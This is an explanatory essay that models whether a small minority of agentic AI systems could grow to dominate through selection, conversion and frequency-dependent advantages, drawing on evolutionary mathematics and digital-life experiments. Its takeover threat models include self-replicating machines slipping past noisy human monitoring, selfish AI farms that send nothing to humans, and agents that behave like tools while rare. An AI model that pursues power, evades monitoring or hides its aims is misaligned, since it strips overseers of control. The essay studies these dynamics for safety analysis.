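# Would agentic AI systems come to control the world if they started as a minority?

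## The question and the terms it needs

An AI system is agentic, and counts as an agent, if it chooses and carries out its own steps toward a goal over time. A coding system that receives the instruction to fix a program, and then reads files, edits them, runs tests and decides what to try next, is an agent. A tool system, or tool, answers or transforms an input and leaves the choice of goals and steps to its user, as a translation program does. Suppose that 1,000 AI systems are in use, and that 10 of them are agents and 990 are tools. On one argument this mix would not last, because competition would raise the agents' share until they controlled most of what happens, even if nobody had ever decided that they should. The argument has four steps:

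1. Agents have an advantage over tools.
2. The advantage raises the agents' share of all AI systems.
3. A larger share brings the agents more money and computing power.
4. Money and computing power bring control.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. Agents might do better work than tools and still stay rare, because few buyers need a system that plans. They might take over most AI work while the proceeds go to the companies that own them. Or they might handle very large sums under rules that leave every important decision with a person.

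### Where the argument comes from

This worry is older than computers. The English writer Samuel Butler published *Darwin Among the Machines* in June 1863 as a letter to the Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He wrote that usefulness to people acts on machines as natural selection acts on plants and animals. He expected machines to end up supreme, though he admitted that they still depended on people to reproduce. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, asked in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) whether unchecked competition would favour minds that devote no resources to what people value. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, listed gaps in the usual argument that superhuman AI threatens human survival ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), and several of them concern the four steps above. Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs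 over Humans*, argued that competition among companies and militaries would favour selfish agents. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry (2026), in *Evolvable AI*, asked under what conditions AI systems could themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. The most recent work, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), presents a mathematical model. One of its simulations starts with equal numbers of six types of AI, from fully aligned with humans to fully self-directed, and follows their shares over 200 generations.

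### Agency as a matter of degree

The line between tools and agents is blurred. Grace illustrates this with a spectrum that starts with a thermostat, followed by one with a better algorithm and then one that also controls the windows intelligently. Much further along is a system that looks for every worthwhile opportunity to keep the room at 68 degrees, which might include upgrading the house, paying for research, influencing the local culture or building a mining empire. At the far end is the utility maximizer, which always takes whichever action scores highest, given its beliefs, on one fixed measure of how good outcomes are. No physical system can do this, because the calculation is intractable. Grace therefore uses "pseudo-agents" for everything that pushes toward a goal but falls short of this ideal, including people. She also suspects that a single spectrum may be too simple, because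 a system's tendency to rewrite itself could vary separately from how consistently it ranks its options.

The systems she calls "weak pseudo-agents" matter most here. They make some outcome much more likely, but they do not search for new ways to produce it or modify themselves to pursue it better. Her example is a machine made of a huge number of if-then rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north." Enough such rules could tidy a house or run somebody's social media account. In an unfamiliar house the machine would probably fail, and it could not work out an unusual new way to tidy. In the terms used here, it is an agent of low degree.

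Buyers have a reason to pay for some agency, because it saves them work. A tool can do nearly the same thinking as an agent, but a person has to look at the objective, decide what to do about it and ask the tool for each piece. An agent does that part too. Buyers also have a reason to stop well short of the maximum. If a system pursues its objective by any route that works, and its user has not managed to describe everything he cares about, more agency means more results he did not want. As minor, anecdotal evidence, Grace suggests that employers would often choose staff who predictably follow the rules over staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. She guesses that the market would settle on a moderate degree of agency, though higher than is good for society, because some of the side effects affect people other than the buyer.

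The degree that sells best may therefore differ from the degree at which a system starts to seek power. Grace imagines an AI system that works to make Walmart profitable. It makes strategic plans and forecasts the business, as a good manager would, and it never considers manipulating everybody's brains, because that is not the kind of behaviour its designers built into it. Systems like this could spread through the whole economy and prove the first two steps of the argument right without any of them wanting control. (They might still acquire some, if people handed decisions to them.)

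Many different goals give a system a reason to seek power by gathering resources, since energy, money and computing power help with almost anything. Two systems can come into conflict even if their goals look compatible. For example, one system's goal might be to make everything red and another's to make everything a cube, with too little energy available to make everything a red cube.

That reason is weaker when the goal is near. A player who cares most about the timed chess game in front of her should not spend the time building up a fortune to invest in better chess. The reason is also weaker when acting on it is difficult. Taking over the world would help a little with nearly any human goal, but it is almost never worth attempting because it would take so much effort and so many resources. Grace accepts that takeover is probably easier for an advanced AI system than for a person. How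 much easier is an empirical question, and it would have to be enormously easier before it became the obvious choice for most goals.

A weak agent might also become a stronger one by itself. According to "coherence arguments" from philosophers and AI researchers, a system with inconsistent preferences does worse by its own standards than it could, and so has a reason to repair them. Grace agrees that some pressure of this kind exists but doubts that it reliably makes preferences consistent. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, ranks bananas equal to oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it ranks the two equal, but its preferences are still circular. A machine made of if-then rules faces no such pressure if none of those rules concerns changing its own rules.

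All these forces have some finite strength, which nobody has measured. A share of 1% would pass one half after six doublings, and people would have far more time to intervene if those took three hundred years rather than three. In one future that Grace sketches, demand stays mostly with systems that transform inputs in a known way, companies find such systems easy to build, and the few AI systems as agentic as humans remain a small part of the economy. She wrote that in August 2022, when text and image generators were the best-known products. Demand for agents has grown a good deal since, which makes that future look less likely but does not settle how agentic buyers will want AI systems to be.

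### What to count

AI systems can be counted in several ways, because the thing that developers copy, the thing that acts and the thing that customers pay for can all be different. Suppose the 1,000 systems run on five trained models, and one of the five runs only as agents. Agents then make up 20% of the models but 1% of the running copies. If each agent finishes 50 jobs a day and each tool finishes 10, the agents do 500 jobs out of 10,400, or just under 5%. Counting models is also ambiguous, because the same model can be a tool in a chat window and an agent once a developer adds software that lets it act repeatedly without a new request. Running copies are the most useful unit for this argument, because people choose between an agent and a tool each time they put a system to work. The agents' number share is their fraction of all the systems in use.

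Their resource share is their fraction of money and computing power, which can be far larger than the number share. If each tool runs on $1,000 of computing a month and each agent on $50,000, the 10 agents use $500,000 out of $1,490,000, about a third. But using resources differs from owning them. Grace points out that AI systems may well receive no wages, since they need none to do the work developers trained them for, and that people would probably own and run them. In that case the earnings go to the owners. A budget an agent can spend as it likes supports the last step of the argument much better than a computing bill its owner pays, so any figure for a resource share needs a note on which it measures.

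The control share is the agents' fraction of the decisions that determine what happens. Ten agents with a third of all computing power could have a control share close to zero if a person reviews everything they propose and often says no. One agent that decides which power stations run in a region could have a lot of control with a very small budget. This is the hardest of the three shares to measure. Grace complains that "control" is vague and need not be zero-sum, because two parties can both gain control over their surroundings. An exact percentage would be false precision, though it is often clear who can overrule whom.

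### When selection applies

An advantage changes a population only if somebody or something acts on it. The fitness of a type of AI system is the rate at which it is kept, copied or expanded, no matter who does this. An agent that solves harder problems than any tool still has low fitness if no company renews it after the trial period. Selection is the change in a population's make-up when some types are kept and copied more than others.

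The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection in 1970. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) describes them as a generally accepted summary, whose generality some authors dispute, mostly over how to treat genetic drift, meaning changes that come about by chance. None of the three mentions genes, and AI systems offer an example of each:

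- **Variation.** Individuals differ in their traits. Two AI systems can differ in how well they plan, or in what goals they pursue.
- **Differential fitness.** Different types survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments. Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and traced which ones developers had made by further training an earlier one. The resulting family trees vary widely in size.
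- **Heredity.** Offspring resemble their parents. In the same data, models from one family have more traits in common than models from different families.

Heredity does not require literal copying. Hendrycks, who calls the condition "retention", also counts imitation and the reuse of designs and datasets when developers train a new model from scratch. He allows for fast change, as long as each version resembles the one just before it. But if every new version differed from its parent in nearly everything, a parent's advantage would be lost before it could build up.

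It is fairly easy, then, to show that AI systems in general meet Lewontin's conditions. The argument about agents also requires agency itself to vary, pass from one version to the next and affect how often systems are kept or copied. The Hugging Face study did not set out to test this; it measured similarity from the models' metadata and the descriptions that developers publish with them. Heredity is the doubtful condition, because where agency comes from the software around a model, a company can run a descendant of an "agent" model as a tool, or a descendant of a "tool" model as an agent, and the family tree would not record the change.

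Laufer and colleagues also found that sibling models on Hugging Face tend to be more like each other than like their parent. In ordinary asexual reproduction, where changes are random, two siblings would usually differ more from each other than either did from the parent, because each would have changed independently. Laufer and colleagues attribute the similarity to fast, directed mutations. Many developers who start from the same model seem to be changing it in the same direction. If they all pushed toward agency, the agents' share could rise quickly without agents having out-reproduced tools in the usual sense.

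In a related process, conversion, existing systems or firms switch type instead of being replaced. Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology, and the example includes both selection and conversion. Users abandoned Internet Explorer for Chrome, which is selection. Microsoft then moved to Edge, which uses the same technology as Chrome. This is conversion, because Chrome's design spread while Microsoft stayed in business. The difference matters when we infer resources from share. Wealth changes hands if firms that use agents drive the others out of the market, but if every firm swaps its tools for agents, the agents' number share can go from 1% to 100% without any change in ownership.

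It also matters who chooses which AI systems get copied. In what Müller and colleagues call a breeder scenario, people choose and set the criteria. In an ecosystem scenario no human chooses, and the systems that copy themselves best spread. The philosopher Maarten Boudry and his co-author Simon Friederich draw a similar distinction between domestication and going feral. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry argues that selection alone does not make AI systems selfish or dangerous, because the result depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and his co-authors answered a commentary by Boudry. Both sides think that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close it is. The starting population of 10 agents and 990 tools fits either scenario, but an "advantage" in a breeder scenario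 is whatever buyers and developers reward, while in an ecosystem scenario it is skill at getting copied.

Finally, the agents' advantage can grow or shrink as their share changes. An agent built to negotiate with other agents has little to do when there are only ten of them and much more when there are five hundred. An agent that profits by reacting faster than its rivals profits most while such agents are rare, and loses its edge once its rivals are agents too. Biologists call this frequency dependence. It can prevent a small minority from growing at all, or let it grow for a while and then stop it well short of a majority.

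## How a minority's share grows, settles or dies out

Hendrycks made his case for selection in words and examples. In April 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen replied in a Marginal Revolution blog post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, that such a large claim needed a model. Biology and economics have many suitable models. Cowen gave Hendrycks's probability of doom as above 80% and could not see how Hendrycks had reached such an extreme conclusion without using any of them. He made a similar demand on the podcast EconTalk. *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* describes a prediction market on whether Cowen would publicly accept by 15 October 2023 that somebody had met his challenge.

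Cowen wanted any such model to include two ideas. The first is selection, in which people copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least in the early days, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. Cowen does not look for ruthless employees or research assistants, and he doubted that everybody else does, though some buyers might want a ruthless system. The second idea is that people can use principal-agent contracts, in which one party sets rewards so that another does what it wants. If AI systems are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average payoff, such a contract might get the best possible result from them. If they are risk-averse, they will shirk somewhat, and if they shirk altogether, people might stop investing in them, which is also a form of selection.

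Both ideas are about where fitness comes from, which a simple model can leave open. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) comes close to Cowen's first idea. It models 512 users who choose and instruct AI assistants by imitating other users who do well. The simple model shows what follows if agents have an advantage, but determining whether they do requires evidence about their work.

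### A constant advantage

In the earlier example of 10 agents and 990 tools, the agents' number share, x, starts at 0.01. Their odds are the ratio of agents to tools, x/(1 − x), which starts at 1 to 99. A round is the period in which buyers and developers decide once, for each system, whether to keep it, drop it or add copies. If each tool leaves an average of w systems of its own type for the next round, and each agent leaves an average of w(1 + s), then s is the agents' advantage. For example, s = 0.05 means that an agent leaves 5% more successors than a tool, on average.

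After one round there are 10w(1 + s) agents and 990w tools. The w cancels in the ratio, and the odds have grown by a factor of 1 + s. The same thing happens every round, so after t rounds:

odds = starting odds × (1 + s)ᵗ

Agents make up half of all systems when the odds reach 1. From a starting share x₀, and with ln for the natural logarithm, this takes

t = ln((1 − x₀)/x₀) / ln(1 + s)

With a 5% advantage, a share of 1% grows to half in about 94 rounds. With a 50% advantage, it takes about 11. At the 5% advantage, a starting share of 0.1% takes about 142 rounds, only 48 more than a share ten times as large. A smaller starting share therefore delays the outcome but doesn't change it.

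The agents' share stays small for most of the delay. With a 5% advantage, agents are still only about 10% of the population after 50 rounds, but they reach half at round 94 and 94% at round 150. The number of tools might also grow throughout. If w is 1.1, the 990 tools become about 7.7 million by the time agents equal them in number, so a tool maker with rising sales could easily miss the shift toward agents.

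The number of years this takes depends on the length of a round. If buyers reconsider their systems monthly, 94 rounds take almost eight years. If they reconsider yearly, 94 rounds take 94 years. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) counts how quickly users adopt or discard agents, and how quickly developers replace them, as part of the "intensity of selection", which it calls crucial for predicting outcomes. The value of s is also smaller when fewer buyers reconsider in each round. If agents are 50% better but only a tenth of buyers reconsider in a given round, s may be nearer 5% than 50%.

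The continuous version of this model is the replicator equation. Let fA be the fitness of agents and fT the fitness of tools, both now measured as growth rates. Then the agents' share changes at the rate

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(fA − fT)

Growth starts slowly because of the factor x(1 − x). A 5% advantage adds about 0.05 percentage points per round when agents are 1% of the population, and 1.25 points when they are half. With more than two types, each type's share grows in proportion to its fitness minus the population's average fitness. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) applied this equation to three types of agent built on the language model Kimi-K2. The agents played games against each other for payoffs. In one game, Coin Game, the population mostly moved toward the same type whatever the starting mix.

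*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) applies the equation to simulated people instead. They work without AI, use it as a complement (it advises and they write) or use it as a substitute (it produces most of the result). Each person observes another chosen at random and is more likely to adopt that person's method if that person is more skilled. In runs that began with 10% early adopters, both kinds of AI use spread through the whole population. When all three methods competed, substitution won, and changing the learning parameters affected only the speed. However, from the 18th generation on, populations of complement users had a higher median skill than populations of substitute users, because their work varied more and so produced more exceptional results to learn from.

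In that model, people switch methods rather than going out of business. The replicator equation still applies, because the chance of switching depends on meeting someone who already uses the better method.

### How small an advantage is enough

Any positive s eventually takes agents to a majority. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) presents an economic model in which this is very harmful. Machines in the model make both consumer goods and new machines, and each new machine runs the same software as its maker. An efficient machine makes one replacement for itself and devotes the rest of its output to consumer goods. Then a few machines appear, for example through a copying error, that make slightly more than one copy of themselves. People still control the electricity, so they can unplug a machine.

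If buyers can see exactly what software a machine runs, prices can contain the invasion. The market can price self-promoting machines at zero, and a firm that owns one then has no reason to give it the electricity it would need to multiply. But suppose buyers see only a noisy signal of how many machines each machine produced, and that the noise never exceeds some amount a in either direction. A signal above 1 + a gives a self-promoting machine away, because no efficient machine could have produced it. Anything lower looks normal. Even if people destroy all the offspring of every machine they catch, a type that makes h copies still grows each generation by a factor of at least

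h × (probability that its signal stays at or below 1 + a)

At h = 1 this equals 1. As h rises slightly above 1, the gain from extra copies is proportional to the excess, while the chance of getting caught starts from zero and at first rises much more slowly. So some small excess is always advantageous. Ely and Szentes conclude that with any noise, however little, the only stable outcome is that machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

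That result gives the direction of change, but the change can be very slow. Suppose the monitoring noise is at most 10% either way and becomes steadily rarer toward the extremes. In that case, a machine that makes 1.01 copies gets caught 0.5% of the time, so its type grows by about 0.5% per generation. If that rate lasted, a 1% share would take about 930 generations to reach half. With noise of at most 1%, the fastest-growing invader gains only about 0.005% per generation and would take about 92,000 generations to reach half. Monitoring that is ten times as accurate therefore makes the invasion a hundred times slower. Invaders would spread faster than this if people dealt less harshly with the machines they caught. An economy with good but imperfect monitoring might have a very long time to improve it.

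Cowen discussed an earlier draft in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Marginal Revolution, October 2023). "We finally have a model of some of these claims," he wrote, and he suggested three changes. First, the draft assumed constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling all inputs doubles output, but he thought rising costs would make it harder for machines to keep reproducing. Second, as he read it, people could only destroy mutant machines they detected, and he suggested that contracts might work better. Third, he suggested that mutant machines might spread by displacing other machines instead of people.

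### Chance

The odds formula treats shares as continuous, but ten agents are few enough that chance could eliminate them all. A buyer might drop one because of a budget cut unrelated to its work. If all ten are lost this way, agents disappear despite their advantage.

The Moran process, which the mathematician Patrick Moran proposed in 1958, includes this kind of chance. The number of systems stays fixed at N. At each step the process picks one system to copy, and any given agent is 1 + s times as likely to be picked as any given tool. It also picks one system at random to remove. The number of agents is therefore 1 + s times as likely to rise by one as to fall by one, however many agents there are.

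This is enough to work out an agent's prospects. Let q be the probability that a single agent's line dies out in a very large population. At the next change in numbers, the agent either disappears, with probability 1/(2 + s), or becomes two, with probability (1 + s)/(2 + s). In the second case both lines have to die out, which has probability q². So

q = 1/(2 + s) + q²(1 + s)/(2 + s)

The solutions are q = 1 and q = 1/(1 + s), and the second is the right one when the advantage is positive. At s = 0.05, a single agent's line dies out about 95.2% of the time and takes over about 4.8% of the time. If there are k agents, all k lines have to fail, so agents take over with probability

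1 − 1/(1 + s)ᵏ

This is about 39% for the ten agents in the example and about 91% for fifty. With no advantage, a single system in a population of a thousand would have a 0.1% chance of taking over.

A single invader with a very small advantage rarely gets past this stage. Its chance is about one in 200 at the 0.5% growth rate from the machine economy, and one in 20,000 at the 0.005% rate.

Whether agents die out by chance depends much more on their number than on their share. *Discrete Event Population Updates* (2026) describes the replicator equation as the standard model for infinite populations and the Moran process as the standard model for finite ones, and notes that the Moran process converges to the replicator equation as the population grows. If 1% of a million systems are agents, there are 10,000 of them, and with a 5% advantage they have almost no risk of dying out by chance. Chance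 is mainly a risk for a new kind of agent that has only a few users.

The chance that a lone agent dies out is weak protection against a takeover if developers keep introducing new ones. If agents have a 5% advantage, it takes an average of 21 introductions before one takes over, and the chance that a hundred independent introductions all fail is below 1%. In practice the introductions would not be independent, since one bad accident could persuade many companies to drop their agents in the same month. This could keep agents rare for longer than the Moran process implies.

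### When the advantage depends on the share

So far s has stayed the same however common agents became. Suppose instead that a lone agent is a slight burden, because websites and suppliers have set up nothing for it to deal with, and that agents become more useful as more of them appear. A simple rule for this is

s(x) = −0.05 + 0.20x

The advantage is zero at x = 0.25. Below 25% agents lose ground, which lowers their advantage further, and above 25% the reverse happens. Agents therefore die out if they start at 24% of the population and take it over completely if they start at 26%. The ten agents in a thousand begin with a disadvantage of 4.8% and would be down to about one after 46 rounds. The outcome in this case depends on the starting share, so the argument that a minority of agents must win fails, even though agents would easily beat tools once they were common.

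Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, found a threshold of this kind in a model economy of AI-run farms. The farms grow hops or barley and have to trade with each other to make beer. Each farm then divides its beer between humans and its own expansion. Selfish farms send nothing to humans. "Norm enforcers" send a fraction h and refuse to trade with any farm that does not follow the same rules. If the selfish farms are a fraction u of the population, they find a willing partner with probability u, and they invest all their beer, so their fitness is u. The enforcers' fitness is (1 − h)(1 − u). The two are equal at

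u = (1 − h)/(2 − h)

If half of the beer goes to humans, selfish farms need more than a third of the population before they start to gain. Below that share they cannot find enough partners. The threshold falls as the enforcers become more generous, reaching 9% at h = 0.9.

A minority can cross a threshold by luck, and Chassang calculates the probability in a Moran process. With ten farms and h = 0.5, one selfish farm among nine enforcers takes over 2.6% of the time, while one enforcer among nine selfish farms takes over about 0.005% of the time. If farms occasionally change type by accident, a threshold that looks safe against one small invasion may eventually be crossed after many. The population can cross in either direction, but it crosses toward selfishness 512 times as easily, so in the long run it consists entirely of enforcers only about 0.2% of the time.

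That could take too long to matter if the population is large and changes of type are rare. With a hundred farms, a single selfish farm has about four chances in a billion billion of taking over.

A minority might also avoid the threshold by changing its behaviour as it grows. Chassang's "pragmatic" norm enforcers keep all their beer and trade with anybody while they are few. They share with humans and exclude other types only once they are a large majority. They are never less fit than selfish farms, so they have no threshold to cross, and when accidental changes are very rare they make up the whole population at least half of the time. Chassang wants this result for farms that benefit humans, but the mathematics does not depend on the benefit to humans. An agent that works exactly like a tool while agents are rare would avoid the disadvantage of being rare in the same way.

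These calculations assume that everybody mixes with everybody. Suppose the ten agents all work on one exchange, alongside 15 tools, and deal only with the systems there. They are 1% of all systems but 40% of those on the exchange, so they have passed a 25% threshold. Separation can also hold back a type that would otherwise win. In the model of AI users, Zhong and colleagues found that strong boundaries between groups could let complement users beat substitute users, because whole groups then competed and the more varied ones did better.

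The advantage can also fall as agents become common:

s(x) = 0.05 − 0.20x

Now a small minority grows, but its advantage shrinks as its share rises and disappears at 25%. If agents reached 40%, they would have a 3% disadvantage and would decline. From any mixed start, the population settles at 25% agents, so a small minority reliably spreads but never becomes a majority.

*Serious Games* (2025), which applies such models to populations of humans and AI systems, lists the Hawk-Dove game as one that typically ends in coexistence. Two animals meet over a resource worth V. A hawk takes it from a dove, two doves share it, and two hawks fight until one is injured and loses C. If a fraction x of the population are hawks, the average payoff to a hawk exceeds the average payoff to a dove by V/2 − xC/2. With V = 0.10 and C = 0.40, the difference is 0.05 − 0.20x, so hawks do better than doves while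 they make up less than a quarter of the population and worse once they make up more. Agents that compete for the same bargains or the same customers could be in a similar position. Cowen's point about rising costs also suggests that agents' advantage would shrink as they multiply, if the things they need, such as computing power, become more expensive and tools need less of them.

Measuring agents' advantage while they are rare cannot show whether it will last, because the advantage may change as their share grows.

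### Conversion

Agents can also gain share through conversion, for example when a company follows a rival in switching to them. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) includes a term for such gains. In its model, AI systems design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each line receives. A trait's share can rise because systems with the trait multiply, and also because systems without it produce successors that have it, which Harris calls immigration.

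Even a little of it can remove a threshold. Take the case in which s(x) = −0.05 + 0.20x, and let m be the fraction of tools that their owners turn into agents each round. Assume for now that nobody turns an agent back into a tool. Selection changes the agents' share by approximately x(1 − x)(−0.05 + 0.20x) per round, and conversion adds m(1 − x). Together:

change in x = (1 − x)(0.20x² − 0.05x + m)

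The factor 1 − x is positive as long as any tools remain, so the sign of the second factor determines whether the agents' share grows or shrinks. With m = 0, the second factor reaches its minimum of −0.003125 at x = 0.125. If m is larger than 0.003125, or about 0.31% per round, the second factor is positive at every share, so there is no threshold and agents take over from any starting share, including zero.

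If owners convert 0.2% of their tools each round, which is below the critical rate, the second factor is zero at x = 0.05 and x = 0.20. A small minority then grows to 5% and stays there, and it takes over only if something pushes it past 20%. If owners convert 0.4% each round, agents starting from 1% reach half after roughly 220 rounds. They spend much of that time around 12%, where selection against them is strongest, and an observer could easily mistake this slow stretch for a permanent plateau. Growth does stop permanently at the 0.2% rate, and the two cases look much alike for a long time.

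If owners convert 0.4% of tools to agents each round but also turn 1% of agents back into tools, the threshold returns. A small minority then settles at about 9.5% and would need to pass about 23% to keep growing. A count of new conversions is therefore of little use without a count of the companies that went back to tools.

Coexistence is much harder to upset this way. With s(x) = 0.05 − 0.20x, converting 0.4% of tools per round moves the resting point from 25% to about 31%. To turn every system into an agent, owners would have to convert 15% of the remaining tools each round, because selection favors tools once agents exceed 25%. A low rate of conversion is therefore decisive if agents were rare only because they need to be more common to do well, but it makes little difference if they do worse as they become more common.

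Conversion is also a likely reason norm enforcement collapsed so quickly in Chassang's simulation. The language model gpt-6-luna made the decisions for 100 farms over 100 rounds, and Chassang ran the simulation ten times for each set of starting rules. When every farm started as a norm enforcer, alignment averaged 27% over the run and fell to about 6% in the last twenty rounds. In theory, a lone selfish farm had almost no chance of taking over a population that size. But after each round the model also revised every farm's rules, rewriting one rule from scratch at about a quarter of the farms. Chassang notes that there are many more ways to move away from a meaningful principle than to return to it. With so much rewriting in one direction, the collapse does not show that selection alone can carry a minority over a threshold. Pragmatic enforcers did better, with average alignment of 33%, but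 they declined too.

### Separating selection from redesign

The Price equation, named after George Price, who published it in the early 1970s, splits any change in a population into a part due to selection and a part due to everything that alters systems along the way. Harris derives a version for populations that change in steps. Let z be any measurable trait, w the number of successors a system leaves, and w̄ the average of w. Then

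change in average z = Cov(w/w̄, z) + average difference in z between a system and its successors

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if systems with more of the trait tend to leave more successors. The last term averages over successors, so a system that leaves more of them counts for more. A system that stays in use counts as its own successor, and any change its owner makes to it in the meantime goes into the last term.

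To apply this to agents, let z be 1 for an agent and 0 for a tool, so that average z is the agents' share. Suppose agents start at 10% with a 5% advantage, and after selection owners convert 2% of the remaining tools. Selection, the covariance term, adds 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.05/1.005, or about 0.45 percentage points, and conversion adds about 1.79 points. The agents' share rises to 12.24%, and selection accounts for a fifth of the increase.

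Someone who saw only the two shares could infer an advantage of about 25%, five times the true figure, because the odds rose from 0.111 to 0.139. They would then expect agents to keep gaining at that rate even if companies stopped converting, and would probably also overestimate how much business was moving to firms that use agents.

The trait can vary by degree. For example, z could be the number of hours a system works before it needs a human decision. If every developer doubles that number in an update, average z doubles while the covariance term stays at zero, so agency would grow a great deal without any competition between agents and tools.

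The Price equation is an accounting identity that holds in every population. It yields a prediction only when someone supplies its two terms for the next round, and measuring those terms requires knowing which systems people dropped, copied and altered. Adoption surveys that report only the share of firms using agents do not contain this information.

The agents' advantage can also change from round to round, and then a simple average can mislead. Suppose their odds double in a good round and fall by 60% in a bad one, perhaps after an accident, and that good and bad rounds alternate. Every two rounds multiply the odds by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so agents that start at 1% are down to about 0.1% after twenty rounds, even though the average of 2 and 0.4 is 1.2, which looks like a 20% advantage. In Harris's model, too, long-run success depends on the geometric mean of growth over the generations, and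 a line of AI systems that does well at first can die out if its descendants do badly.

For a population of 1,000 systems that starts with ten agents, the cases compare as follows. Every row except the second ignores chance.

| Case | Rule per round | What happens to the 1% share | What a different starting share would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant advantage | s = 5% | Reaches half after about 94 rounds, then nearly everything | Only the delay |
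| Constant advantage with chance | s = 5%, Moran process | Takes over 39% of the time, otherwise dies out | The odds of survival, through the number of agents |
| Advantage rises with share | s = −0.05 + 0.20x | Dies out | The outcome: above 25%, agents take over |
| Advantage falls with share | s = 0.05 − 0.20x | Grows to 25% and stays there | Nothing in the end |
| Threshold with slow conversion | s = −0.05 + 0.20x; 0.2% of tools become agents | Grows to 5% and stays there | The outcome: above 20%, agents take over |
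| Threshold with faster conversion | s = −0.05 + 0.20x; 0.4% of tools become agents | Reaches half after roughly 220 rounds, then nearly everything | Only the delay |
| Coexistence with conversion | s = 0.05 − 0.20x; 0.4% of tools become agents | Grows to about 31% and stays there | Nothing in the end |
| Alternating rounds | Odds double, then fall by 60% | Dies out | Only the delay |

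## Experiments in which digital replicators start rare

The growth formulas show what happens to a rare type if we assume it has an advantage. Experiments with self-copying programs don't require that assumption. Researchers set the rules of a small simulated world, and some types turn out to leave more copies than others.

### Parasites in Tierra

Tierra is a simulated computer with room for about 60,000 instructions. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), the biologist Thomas Ray started each run with a single program of 80 instructions, which he had written by hand and called the ancestor. All it can do is find its own beginning and end, reserve a block of memory of the same size, copy itself there one instruction at a time, and start again. Tierra gives each program processor time in turn. Once the memory is 80% full, it begins to remove programs, mostly those that are old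 or cause many errors. Random changes to single bits create variation.

The memory was empty, so the ancestor had no competition and filled it with about 375 copies. Competition began when a mutation produced a different type, which then made up one program in 375, or about 0.3%.

One such mutation changes a single bit in instruction 42, which is part of a marker for the start of the copying routine. The change turns that marker into the one for the end of the program. A program born with this mutation measures itself as 45 instructions long instead of 80, so its offspring lack the copying routine and cannot reproduce alone. But Tierra lets programs run each other's code, though not overwrite it, so these short offspring use the copying routine of any normal program within 200 to 400 instructions. Ray called such a program a parasite. It does its host no direct harm, but it reproduces faster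 because it has less to copy.

The parasites spread from a single mutant but never take over. When hosts become scarce, most parasites have none within reach and produce errors, so Tierra removes them and the hosts recover. The numbers of both types cycle indefinitely around a balance similar to the one in the Hawk-Dove game, instead of settling at it.

Some programs of 79 instructions were resistant to parasites. They dominated several runs for long periods, during which parasites kept appearing but failed to spread. Ray also tested the resistance by placing one parasite between two resistant programs, and the parasite reproduced a little before it disappeared. Because it made up a third of that starting population, the evidence about rare parasites comes from the longer runs. Occasionally a parasite of 51 instructions overcame the resistance. Ray tried fifteen variants of that length against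 a resistant program, and only one could persist.

Later types did take over. "Hyper-parasites" captured the processor of any parasite that ran their copying routine and made it copy them instead, which drove the parasites to extinction. Programs of 61 instructions then came to dominate, although they could reproduce only beside a similar program. A lone mutant of this kind should have had no partner and stayed below the threshold for spreading. Ray attributes its success to the hyper-parasites, which had left a population of close relatives that could serve as partners. Cheaters of 27 instructions eventually invaded these groups too. Whether a rare type succeeded in Tierra depended heavily on which programs already filled the memory.

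### Self-copiers from random code

*Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) starts without any self-copying programs, whereas Ray started with one. Its main experiments use a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each initially a string of 64 random bytes, in a programming language with ten commands. In every epoch, the simulation joins the programs in random pairs, runs each pair as a single program, and then separates the halves. As a pair runs, either program can overwrite itself or its partner. The number of programs never changes, and there is no score or goal.

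Within 16,000 epochs, 40% of 1,000 runs produced a string that copied itself over whatever partner it met and filled the soup with its copies. In one run that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues traced byte by byte, the first self-copying string appeared around epoch 2,355.

A successful copier spreads fast, typically reaching half the programs in a soup of n in about log n epochs. A type that doubled every epoch would grow from one program to half of 131,072 in 16 epochs. On a grid where programs can meet only their near neighbours, copiers can advance only at the edge of the area they already fill. The time therefore grows with the length of the grid's sides, which is about 362 programs for a square grid of 131,072.

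In the cleanest test of rarity, one hand-written copier was planted in a fresh random soup, which then ran for 128 epochs. The copier started as 0.0008% of the population and took over in 22% of the runs, compared with 3 runs in 1,000 without a planted copier. So most lone copiers were lost, even though nearly everything around them was random code. When the copier is the second program in its pair, which happens half the time, the other program's code runs first and may destroy it. In a Moran process, a single individual with a fitness advantage of about 28% would have the same chance of taking over. If ten copiers were planted and their fates were independent, at least one would succeed about 92% of the time.

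It can be much harder for a first copier to arise than for a planted one to spread. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the shortest copier that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues managed to write takes 60 bytes. None arose by itself in billions of executions, but a planted one often took over quickly. In a version of the language Forth, a copier can be a single byte long, and copiers arose and took over in almost every run within 1,000 epochs.

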